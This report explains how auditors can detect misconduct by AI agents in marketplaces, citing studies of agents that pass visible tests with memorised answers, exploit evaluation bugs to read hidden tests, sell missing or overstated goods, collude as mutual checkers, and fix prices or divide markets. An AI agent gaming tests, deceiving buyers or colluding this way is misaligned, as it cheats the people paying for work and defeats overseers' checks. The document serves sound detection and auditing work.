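The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but varied widely on the hidden ones, so a buyer who relied on the visible tests could hardly have told good work from bad. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden pass rates under all three of the revision procedures that Zhao and colleagues tried. Gaps were also larger on larger tasks. The worst was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. In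 the most blatant case, an agent delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs instead of a program that translates source code for a machine to run.

A positive gap isn't always evidence of gaming, though Zhao and colleagues treat it as such. An agent that builds each feature honestly but lacks the skill to make the features work together leaves the same gap. In their data, weaker models had larger gaps, which a lack of skill explains at least as well as gaming does. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn reward hacking, explicitly declines to infer gaming from a failed hidden test. Its monitor flags a program only if the program copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them.

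Hidden tests also miss some gaming. In the benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025), Claude Code three times used a shortcut that passed both sets of tests, because the test cases covered the problem poorly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting a shortcut in the task so that software can record with certainty whether the agent took it. A marketplace could plant shortcuts in occasional decoy jobs, but this would detect only the kinds of shortcuts its operators had thought of.

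### A comparison with peers

The firm with the invoices could learn more from hidden tests by comparing agents. In this invented example, it hires five agents for 40 programming jobs each. Every job has ten visible and ten hidden tests.

| Agent | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| B | 98% | 91% | 7 points |
| C | 97% | 88% | 9 points |
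| D | 98% | 89% | 9 points |
| E | 99% | 61% | 38 points |

Agents A to D have an average gap of 8.5 points. This is a fairer baseline than zero, because hidden tests are often harder. E's gap is 29.5 points above that average.

The auditor should first rule out chance. Tests within a job tend to fail together, so the independent observations are jobs, not individual tests. If the gap varies from job to job with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between E and its peers is √(20²/40 + 20²/160), or about 3.5 points. The excess is more than eight times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

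E may also have had harder jobs. Suppose the peers' gap averaged 19 points on large jobs and 5 on small ones, and that large jobs made up a quarter of their work but three-quarters of E's. With E's mix, the peers would have had a gap of 0.75 × 19 + 0.25 × 5 = 15.5 points. The difference in mix accounts for 7 points of E's excess and leaves 22.5.

Several innocent explanations remain. E may be a worse programmer than the others, its instructions may have omitted something that the hidden tests require, or the firm may have run the hidden tests on a different version of some software. The auditor can distinguish these from gaming by rerunning the visible tests with new names and amounts on the invoices. A program written to do the task, even badly, should still pass most of them, while one that stores the expected answers will fail nearly all. The auditor can also read the code, since there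 is little legitimate reason for a program to contain a list of the test invoices.

The comparison fails if the peers are also cheating, because a gap they all share will look normal. It also can't show whether E's operator told it to cheat. The auditor needs E's instructions to determine that.

### How to count the jobs on which an agent cheated

An auditor that identifies gamed jobs has to decide how to count them in the worker's record. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In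 one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
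| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

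The estimates differ so much partly because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A simple pass rate would change less. An agent with 60 honest successes, 25 failures and 15 gamed jobs has a pass rate of 60% if gamed jobs count as failures, 71% if they are discarded and 75% if they count as successes. But a marketplace that ranks agents by the hardest work they have completed would have the same problem as METR if gaming is concentrated in the hardest jobs. For a buyer, counting gamed jobs as failures makes the most sense because the buyer did not get what it paid for, even if the agent could have done the job honestly.

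### Bunched scores and split jobs

An auditor can use the payment rules to decide where to look. A fixed threshold gives a worker a reason to reach it but not to exceed it. Suppose a buyer pays for translations that an automated grader scores at 80 or above out of 100, and one worker's last 200 deliveries include 4 that scored 76 to 79 and 90 that scored 80 to 83. If the worker weren't aiming for the threshold, the scores would normally be spread more evenly on either side of it.

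However, an honest worker that revises each translation until it reaches 80 and then stops would produce the same cluster of scores. To tell the two apart, the auditor can rescore the translations with a second grader that the worker has never seen. Honest revisions should still score near 80, while text written to exploit the first grader's quirks should score much lower.

A fixed fee per job also tempts an agent to split one job into many. If an agent earns $2 per job plus one cent per record, cleaning 1,000 records earns it $12 as one job and $110 as 50 jobs of 20 records each. The payment record would show 50 payments between the same two parties within a short time, and the instructions for the jobs would be nearly identical. Hidden tests would not reveal the splitting if the work in every job was good.

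Agents also split jobs for legitimate reasons, because a model can read only so much text at once and small jobs can run in parallel. The auditor needs to know who chose to split the job and whether the principal would have accepted the total price. If each request includes a reference to the task that led to it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends, the auditor can add up the 50 fees and compare the total with the price of a single job.

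### Completed sales of missing or misdescribed goods

A record of a sale of goods often contains only the seller's description of them. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated second-hand market where they knew what every seller really had, because the platform stored each item's owner and condition separately from the seller's claims. They ran three versions, each with 100 AI agents that traded for 30 simulated days. They gave the agents invented personalities and items from a public sample of eBay listings. The platform recorded a sale as completed when both sides confirmed it, whether or not the buyer had received the promised item.

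Wang and colleagues looked for six types of failure:

| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| F1, quality | States a better condition than the item's recorded one |
| F2, unowned | Lists an item that it does not have |
| F3, overcommitment | Promises one item to several buyers |
| F4, premature close | Tries to confirm a sale before the required inspection, meeting or delivery date |
| F5, personal information | Shares or requests private details, or tries to move payment or conversation off the platform |
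| F6, unverified trust | Claims a reputation that the platform's records do not support |

F1 to F3 were identified mainly from the inventory and transaction records. A language model judged F4, F6 and the messages in F5. People relabelled 200 of the model's judgments and agreed with 188.

Wang and colleagues then audited every completed sale. They checked whether the seller had the item when the sale was completed and whether it had overstated the item's condition. If there was a problem and the buyer had inspected the item before confirming, they assumed the buyer would have noticed and refused, so they removed the sale. If the buyer had not inspected the item, they kept the sale. They also linked sales to all six types of failure. They counted a failure only if it concerned that sale's listing, item, messages or photos, and the platform had not caught it by the time the sale was completed.

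To compare models, they copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran it for another week, with the model under test controlling 20 of the 100 agents. Ordinary instructions told these agents to be truthful. Adversarial instructions also told them to get money from other agents by means such as overstating items' condition and listing items they did not own. In the table, "problem sales" is the share of all sales agreed to by the tested sellers that were completed with a missing or overstated item. The last column gives the share of all agreed deals that survived the audit but involved one of the six failures by a tested agent.

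| Model under test | Problem sales, ordinary instructions | Problem sales, adversarial instructions | Survived the audit with a failure, ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% | 33.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% | 24.7% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% | 26.7% |

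Adversarial instructions more than doubled the share of problem sales, but the platform's own completion rate fell only from 86% to 83%, so a marketplace that monitored completions would have noticed very little.

Many of the 141 problem sales under ordinary instructions may have resulted from poor bookkeeping. In 126 of the 141, the seller had already used the item in another sale. The platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, and it does not explicitly mark for sellers which items they have promised or sold. One GPT-5.4-mini agent sold a phone charger, listed it again and completed three more sales of it. Its note at the time was about clearing a queue of offers. When Wang and colleagues instead gave agents sales targets and deadlines, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, although the share of problem sales was slightly lower, at 13.8%.

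The audit depends heavily on the assumption that inspection works, but in the simulation it mostly did not. The inspection tool returned a quality value stored with the listing. If the item did not exist, that value was drawn at random from the range the seller had claimed. In 1,407 of the 1,422 sales that the audit struck out, the buyer had seen a value consistent with the description. The struck-out sales therefore indicate what reliable inspection might have prevented, but they do not measure how often these buyers refused. The assumption that buyers would refuse does have some support. In 38 deals under adversarial instructions, inspection returned a value below the description, and the buyers cancelled 31 of them.

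Reliable inspection would also have removed most of the reward for cheating. Adversarial instructions raised the tested agents' average weekly earnings from $20.19 to $32.80 before the audit, but only from $17.65 to $18.18 after it. The pre-audit increase is fragile because it depends on how Wang and colleagues treated a few implausibly high costs.

### Complaints about sellers that change their names

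BazaarBench does not simulate refunds, returns or disputes. In a real market, this evidence is easy to obtain because the marketplace already records it, and an auditor can compare a seller's refund rate with that of others selling similar goods. But refunds and complaints arrive late, some come from dishonest buyers, and buyers who never notice a problem will not report it. A seller can also open a new account with no complaint history.

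*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated this in a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers. One dishonest operator ran three, six or nine of the sellers under separate names and advertised poor cars as better ones. The researchers built in this deception, so the experiment tests how well buyers protect themselves, not whether agents would lie unprompted. A poor car was worth $5,000 to a buyer, but prices for a "good" one started at $27,500, so a buyer who believed the description could lose more than $20,000.

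After each purchase, the buyer could vote the seller up or down. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while dishonest sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was a clear warning, but buyers did not use it consistently. The dishonest operator took less than 5% of revenue when it ran three of the 12 sellers and 10–17% when it ran nine. These shares are far below its share of the sellers, partly because buyers became wary. Buyers made about ten offers per round when three sellers were dishonest and six when nine were, so honest sellers probably lost some business too.

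Whenever a name's rating fell below 0.3, the operator retired it and started a new one at 0.8. A seller rated 0.8 might therefore be fairly honest or brand new. An auditor should add up complaints by operator, which requires linking each operator's accounts, for example through their funding.

Buyers can be taught to be more careful. Karten and colleagues instructed some buyers to compare the price and the seller's rating with the claimed quality, which cut the dishonest operator's share of revenue by about 30% when it ran six sellers. They also trained a small model as a buyer, and it then detected 92% of the dishonest sellers, up from 88% before training.

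### Checkers that approve work without the required evidence

When a second agent checks the work, an auditor should look at who checks whom. If a marketplace assigns 50 checkers at random, a worker with 40 jobs should get any one checker about once. If one checker approved 25 of them, somebody probably influenced the assignments. There may be an innocent reason, such as few checkers knowing the subject, so the auditor also needs to know what the checker saw before approving each job.

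*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that repeatedly checked each other's work. In each round, both agents examined a piece of code, recorded whether it had a bug, and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, which was 2,000 to 24,000 characters long. But the agents could exchange evidence only in two rounds of 200-character messages, so the only way to comply was to reject. The reward usually favoured acceptance, because agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched whether the partner had done its task correctly.

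Cahyono defined a round as collusive if both agents accepted. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs at their second collusive round, then resumed copies of each history with one condition changed. The table gives the share of later rounds that were collusive.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
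| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message for each violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The collusion continued after the reward ended. Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion, but the agents' memory was enough to sustain it. These rates may overstate how persistent such collusion generally is, because Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten rounds and tested them in only one kind of game.

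When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one agent in each pair, the agents that stayed still accepted in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of their verdicts, while the newcomers never accepted. If the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept as well. Collusion formed again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 for DeepSeek and 13 of 15 for Gemini when the newcomer was the same model, and in 69 of 90 runs when it was a different model.

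Rotating checkers would therefore have given an auditor useful evidence, though it would not have fixed the problem permanently. New checkers always began by rejecting, even with the reward on. The first few verdicts after a rotation are the most informative, because the new checker has not yet adapted to the old one's habits.

An auditor could have found the violations in this game without testing any of the work, since a log of at least 2,000 characters can't fit into a few short messages. If a marketplace stored what each checker received alongside its approval, auditors could make the same comparison for real work.

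Work approved without the required evidence may still be good. Cahyono considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation when nobody can follow the rule, and is more concerned that the habit continued after the reward stopped. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the agents that had colluded read the logs and accepted only 2 of the 135 faulty pieces. An auditor who finds approvals without evidence should first find out whether the checker could have obtained it, because fixing an impossible rule may do more good than replacing the checker.

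## How are prices and bids screened for collusion?

Collusion between sellers is harder for a buyer to notice than faulty code or a missing delivery, because the buyer still gets what it ordered and can't easily tell that the price would have been lower if the sellers had competed. If the collusion is tacit, the record of prices, bids and sales may be the only evidence, so auditors run screens on that record.

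Competition authorities developed screens to find cartels of human managers. Auditors now have a reason to apply these screens to AI agents, because pricing software in experiments reached high prices without anyone telling it to.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs in a simulated market and let them learn by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. An action was one of 15 prices and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 225 = 3,375 entries. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on the table. They could not exchange messages and started with no information about demand.

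In the baseline market, each unit costs $1 to make (the dollar sign is only for convenience). The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The competitive price works out at $1.473. Each seller then serves 47% of customers, and 6% buy nothing. The monopoly price is $1.925, at which 27% of customers would buy nothing. These prices agree with the paper, which gives a margin of about 47% in the competitive case and about twice that under full collusion. The price index for this market is therefore

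index = (price − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473).

When both programs settled on the same constant price, the most common one was about $1.78, which scores 0.68. Calvano and colleagues report a profit index, which puts profits on the same scale, and a price of $1.78 scores 0.87 on that index. The profit index is higher because profits barely rise as the price nears the monopoly level. Across all the learning settings they tried, the average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

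Researchers tested why the prices stayed high by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its price about 13%, from $1.78 to roughly $1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In over 95% of cases, the program that cut first lost more than it gained. Programs with no memory could not retaliate against a price cut, and they charged close to the competitive price.

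This is good evidence of enforcement because the researchers observed the punishment directly. The main doubt is whether real sellers would use programs that learn so slowly. With typical settings, the programs took 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a seller that changes its price once an hour.

### Language models in the same market

A language model can set prices without any such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods per run. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other added that pricing below a competitor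 usually leads to more sales. Neither version mentioned cooperation.

Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the competitive level in their 21 runs each. Agents whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged an average of $1.69 over the last 50 periods, an index of 0.48. Agents told to protect profitability charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to monopoly profits. An auditor who read only the principals' instructions would have found nothing wrong with either version.

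The effect also appeared in auctions where two agents bid for an item that both valued equally. Competition should drive the bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Bidders whose instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments kept an average of 11.5% of the value as profit, compared with 0.6% for bidders whose instructions stressed that higher bids win more often.

The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than for the Q-learners. Fish and colleagues measured how each agent's price moved with its rival's previous price. When the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower under the profitability instruction and 0.2 cents lower under the other instruction. They interpret this as consistent with rewards and punishments. But prices also move together without punishment. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the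 Cartel?*, calculate that a seller in this market that cares only about its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut. The responses that Fish and colleagues measured are smaller than that, so they can't establish that the agents were punishing price cuts.

The agents' notes offer better evidence of motive. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by an average of 3.9 cents, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Replacing the notes with a plan to undercut lowered the price by 3.8 cents. Avoiding price wars therefore seems to be one reason for the high prices, although this does not show that the rival would have started one.

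Researchers have since repeated the experiments with newer models. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the profitability instruction. Tran and Yu repeated both the Q-learning and the language-model experiments.

| Agents | Study | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | Tran and Yu | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, undercutting instruction | Fish and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.55 |
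| GPT-5.2, profitability instruction | Fish and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2, eight sessions | Tran and Yu | 1.23 | 0.27 |

High prices have thus persisted after a change of model, but they do not always look like a successful cartel. In Tran and Yu's sessions, GPT-5.2 priced above the monopoly level on average but gained little from it, and only two of the eight sessions had a cartel-like outcome. The open model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.13. A small untrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 13 while earning about an eighth of the competitive profit, which is better described as incompetence than collusion. An auditor should therefore calculate both indexes where possible. Even when both are high, they do not show whether anyone would punish a price cut. A forced-deviation test, like the one Calvano and colleagues ran, checks for that by making one agent cut its price and recording how its rivals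 respond.

### Markets divided between sellers

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had pairs of identical language-model agents run two firms that could each make two goods. The agents chose quantities for 50 rounds, and the price of each good was $100 minus half the total quantity supplied. In the main set-up, one firm could make the first good for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

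To measure how far the firms had divided the market, Lin and colleagues calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for each good, which is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. It is 0.5 for two equal sellers and 1 for a single seller. Firms with different costs would specialise somewhat even without colluding. If these firms competed, the cheaper producer of each good would make 64% of it, giving an index of 0.54. But in a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm stopped making the good that cost it more to produce, and the index reached 1. Buyers' total gain from trade fell to 73% of the competitive level, not far above the 67% expected under full monopoly.

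The agents also divided the market when the costs were $49 and $50, a difference too small to explain the division, since competing firms would have shared each good almost equally. Lin and colleagues tested six models and found that many could divide markets, though only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers. The GPT-4.1 agents never re-entered a market they had left. Lin and colleagues attribute this to fear of retaliation, but an agent that repeats what has worked would also stay out.

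To catch market division, an auditor needs to know which seller supplied each product, region or customer over time. A rising concentration index is a useful flag, but the index also rises when one seller is better or its rival closes.

### Screens inherited from cartel enforcement

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that electricity regulators routinely screen prices and bids for compression and sudden shifts. Researchers have also trained machine-learning models to distinguish collusive from competitive public tenders, using features such as the spread of the bids and whether bidders take turns winning. All such screens compare observed prices and bids with what competition is assumed to produce, so they give misleading results when that assumption is wrong.

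The simplest screen is to check for prices that vary too little. Competing sellers' prices usually vary because the sellers have different costs and pass on changes at different times. Members of a cartel have reason to hold prices steady, because each change requires new coordination and might look like cheating. Suppose five agents quote $92, $97, $101, $108 and $112 for similar translation jobs, and a few months later quote $118, $119, $120, $121 and $122. The standard deviation has fallen from 7.9% of the average price to 1.3%, while the average has risen by 18%. That deserves a closer look, but the agents may have adopted the same pricing software, or a common supplier may now account for most of their costs.

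Low price variance is especially weak evidence of collusion among software agents that sell at fixed list prices, such as the data services that charge $0.001 per call. In Calvano and colleagues' baseline market, costs and demand never change, so competing sellers would also have charged constant prices, but the colluding programs ended up alternating between prices in 36% of sessions. A screen for low variance could have missed those sessions while flagging competing sellers.

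A structural break is a sudden, lasting change in how prices relate to costs and demand, which may happen when a cartel forms or collapses. An auditor estimates the relationship over an earlier period, uses it to predict later prices, and checks whether the predictions become consistently too high or too low. For example, if reports used to sell for $5 plus 1.2 times the cost of computing, and from March they sell for $8 plus 1.2 times that cost, something other than computing costs has added $3.

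A sudden change in prices can have an innocent explanation, such as a new fee, a better product or the exit of a rival. An auditor who tests every week of the year for a break will also tend to find one by chance, and so needs a stricter cut-off. A break is more convincing if the date to test was fixed in advance. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a study of German petrol stations which found that prices rose substantially in local duopolies after both stations switched to algorithmic pricing.

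Auditors often check whether different bidders' bids move together in ways that public information does not explain. Economists associate this approach with Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye, who worked on highway contracts. The auditor predicts each bid from facts such as the size of the job and the bidder's location, then subtracts the prediction from the actual bid to get the residual. If two bidders decide independently, their residuals should be unrelated. Suppose that over four jobs one agent's residuals are +$4, −$3, +$5 and −$6, and another's are +$3, −$2, +$6 and −$7. The correlation is 0.98. Both agents bid more than predicted on the same two jobs and less on the other two, for reasons that the public facts do not explain.

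The two agents may have agreed on their bids, but they may also both have noticed that the first and third jobs were harder than the description suggested, or have bought from a supplier whose prices the auditor never saw. Agents built on the same model can have correlated residuals without any contact. Four jobs are also far too few for a real test.

This kind of pairwise comparison can catch conduct that price levels do not reveal. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider bidders whose individual bids look normal but move together. Suppose two bidders in an auction where the highest bid wins each bid anywhere from $0 to $1 with equal likelihood. If they bid independently, the seller receives an average of 67 cents. If their bids always match, the seller receives an average of 50 cents, but each bidder's own history looks the same as before, so no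 amount of data on one bidder alone would reveal the matching.

Some tests look for choices that no competing bidder would make, whatever its costs, so auditors don't have to estimate those costs. Sylvain Chassang and colleagues developed such tests in 2022 and applied them to real procurement auctions. Suppose an agent wins 200 contracts with bids that average $100, and the next-lowest bid is always at least 3% higher. The agent could have raised every bid by 2%, won the same contracts and earned about $400 more. A competing bidder should eventually notice this. A cartel might leave the gap on purpose to ensure its designated member wins.

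The auditor still has to consider that the agent may be bad at bidding, or may have had good reason to expect a close rival who never appeared. The test also needs the losing bids, which a marketplace may not publish. Because the test allows for a wide range of honest behaviour, it misses many cartels. In this example, the other cartel members could pass just by bidding closer to the winner.

### Regret audits

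The question of whether a different price would have earned more can also be asked of a single seller's ordinary sales. Hartline and colleagues made it the basis of an audit that requires no access to the pricing program or to rivals' records. The measure they use is calibrated regret. The auditor looks for the rule "whenever you charged this price, charge that one instead" that would have increased the seller's profit most:

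regret = highest average, over all such rules, of (profit at the replacement price − actual profit).

If the two sellers of data reports from the first section, whose costs are $2 a report, both charge the monopoly price of $11, either could raise its daily profit from $81 to about $91 by cutting its price to $8.75 while the other stays at $11. Its regret is therefore about $10 a day. At the competitive price of $8, regret is zero. The calculation leaves out the rival's response to a cut so that a seller that keeps its price high only because it fears retaliation still shows high regret.

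The rule has to allow a different replacement for each price the seller charged. Suppose the rival charges $6 on half of all days and $14 on the other half, and the seller responds with $8.50 and $10.50. The seller earns $84.50 a day on average. No single fixed price would have earned more, so a weaker test that considers only fixed prices finds no regret. But charging $7.50 instead of $8.50, and $9.50 instead of $10.50, would have earned $86.50. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that one seller can manipulate certain common learning algorithms into charging high prices much of the time, and both sellers would still pass the weaker test.

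In practice, the auditor doesn't know what would have sold at a price the seller did not charge. The 2024 audit solves this by having the seller choose its prices partly at random. The seller records three things in each round:

- the price it posted
- the quantity it sold
- the probability with which it might have posted each possible price.

If the seller posts $8.75 in 5% of rounds, the auditor can use those rounds to estimate what $8.75 would have earned in the rest, giving each one 20 times its normal weight. This only works if the seller posts each price on the list at least occasionally. Many honest sellers would not, for instance because they prefer prices ending in 99 cents. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For prices the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the most profitable sales consistent with the data, and the seller passes if its regret is still low.

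The number of observations needed depends mostly on how often the seller posts each price and how small a regret the auditor wants to detect. As a rough guide, suppose one customer arrives per round and half of customers would buy at $8.75. Estimating that share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 rounds at that price. The audit needs about 7,700 rounds in total if the seller posts that price 5% of the time, or about 38,000 if the seller posts it 1% of the time. Comparing many prices or allowing for changes in demand takes more rounds. A data service with thousands of sales a day could collect enough data in about a week, but a market the size of Project Deal, with 186 sales, could not.

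Language-model agents are also difficult to screen because they usually output a price, not a set of probabilities over prices. Hartline and colleagues suggest approximating those probabilities with the mix of prices in a short window, which works if the seller's strategy changes slowly. An agent that rewrites its plan between periods may not meet that condition.

The audit calls a seller "plausibly" non-collusive if its regret is low for at least one cost within a range that the auditor considers possible. This gives sellers with private costs the benefit of the doubt, but it also lets a cartel pass if the range extends too high. The report's two example sellers, who charge $11, have high regret if their cost is $2, but they pass if the auditor believes it could be $6.50, because $11 would then be exactly the competitive price. In simulations with Q-learners, Hartline and colleagues likewise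 found that the audit measured high regret when the range of possible costs was narrow and accurate, and low regret when it extended far above the true cost. An auditor therefore needs invoices or other evidence of costs.

An honest seller can also fail the audit because it sets prices badly, as the untrained model that priced far above the monopoly level presumably would. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good pricing algorithms exist and sellers can adapt them to pass. That is a reasonable argument for requiring the audit as a condition of using a marketplace, but failing still does not prove collusion. Passing does not rule it out either. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, bidders whose bids moved together showed no more regret than honest bidders with equally noisy bids.

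### False flags among 4,950 pairs

Pairwise screens also produce many false positives in large markets. A hundred agents form 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 248 pairs even if every agent is honest.

Now suppose ten pairs are colluding and the test catches eight of them.

| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 10 | 8 |
| Innocent | 4,940 | 247 |
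| Total | 4,950 | 255 |

Only 8 of the 255 flags, or 3%, are correct. Even if the test caught all ten, less than 4% of its flags would be correct.

The standard remedy is a stricter cut-off. Dividing 5% by the number of pairs gives a false-positive rate of about 1 in 99,000 for each pair, which keeps the chance of any false flag in the whole market to at most 5%. For two agents that have bid in 200 of the same auctions, this raises the correlation needed for a flag from about 0.14 to about 0.31. The auditor will then miss weaker collusion unless it has more data.

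But this correction only accounts for chance, and honest bidders can be correlated for real reasons. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions in which 39 bidders competed for the right to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions. They found so much correlation among presumably honest pairs that a screen with a 5% false-positive rate would need a cut-off between 0.50 and 0.81. That is 20 to 32 times what chance alone would require, and more data would not lower it. With a cut-off of 0.50, they estimate that a coalition of five could take 4.6% of the seller's revenue without being flagged.

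Those pairs may not all have been honest. Xu and colleagues traced 40 bidding identities in this market to 23 operators, so some of the correlation comes from operators bidding under several names. An auditor should merge identities that share an operator before running the screen, which also reduces the number of pairs. If 60 operators ran the 100 agents, 1,770 pairs would remain.

The auditor can also check whether the flags cluster. Ten colluding pairs could be ten separate conspiracies or one cartel of five agents, since five agents form ten pairs. With a single cartel, eight of the flags would fall within one group of five. If the flags on honest pairs were scattered at random, a cluster that dense would appear somewhere in the market only about one time in eight. But five honest agents with the same supplier would produce a similar cluster, so the auditor should check for common suppliers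 first.

A second test can remove most of the innocent pairs if it doesn't depend on the same facts as the first. Suppose it also catches 80% of colluding pairs and flags 5% of innocent ones. Of the 8 guilty and 247 innocent pairs flagged by the first test, about 6 guilty and 12 innocent pairs will then fail both, so a third of the remaining flags are correct, up from 3%. Screening the same pairs for a simultaneous price rise would help much less, because a shared supplier's price increase could explain both the rise and the correlated bids. The supplier's invoices and any messages between the agents would be more useful.

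## What do agents' messages add to the record of what they did?

Messages can help an auditor choose between explanations that fit the same bids. Suppose two translation agents' bids rise and fall together. An agreement becomes much more likely if the log shows that one agent proposed to the other that neither quote below $118. If the log instead contains a notice from their common supplier that computing will cost 15% more from Monday, the agents are probably innocent.

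Messages can reveal plans, offers and threats that may leave no trace in any other record. A plan shows the intended prices before any agent charges them. An offer to skip Tuesday's job if the other agent skips Thursday's explains two missing bids that might otherwise look like lack of interest. Threats are especially hard to detect from prices. If one agent warns that it will respond to any price cut by pricing at $95 for a month, and the warning works, no agent cuts its price and the threatened response never appears in the price record.

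However, messages alone prove little, because proposing a cartel takes almost no effort. The other agent may never read the proposal, or may accept it and then undercut. Language models also write untrue things. In Project Deal, for example, an agent falsely blamed a late reply on moving house. Before relying on a message, an auditor should check that the recipient received it before acting, then did what it described, and would probably have acted differently without it.

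### Price floors in an auction chat

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated auction in which the agents could message one another, unlike the price-setting agents in the last section. Each game had three buyers and three sellers, all of them language models, and lasted eight rounds. The agents submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and each had instructions to maximise its total profit. The agents were told that the messaging channel was like WhatsApp, how to send a message, and that they could stay silent. The prompt contained no suggestions about what to discuss.

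All 13 models sometimes used the channel to coordinate prices. Sellers proposed minimum prices, took turns at winning the best trades, and urged one another not to undercut. OpenAI's o3 gave the logs an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, and was 51% for o3's own games.

Precise proposals are the easiest to check against what happened next. In one game, a Grok 4 seller proposed that the three sellers ask $67, $68 and $68 in that round. If each seller had otherwise been equally likely to choose any of 20 prices, the chance of all three matching the plan by luck would be 1 in 8,000 (1 ÷ 20³). The chance is higher if their costs already made prices near $68 likely, and the agreement may then have made no difference.

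The experiment's published results are quoted messages and o3's scores, with no systematic comparison of agreed prices with actual ones, or of prices with and without the channel. One Claude Sonnet 4 seller wrote that the sellers had pushed prices from $66 to $83, but buyers might have paid more in those rounds anyway. The results are good evidence that models will propose price-fixing without any prompting, but much weaker evidence of how much the price-fixing cost buyers.

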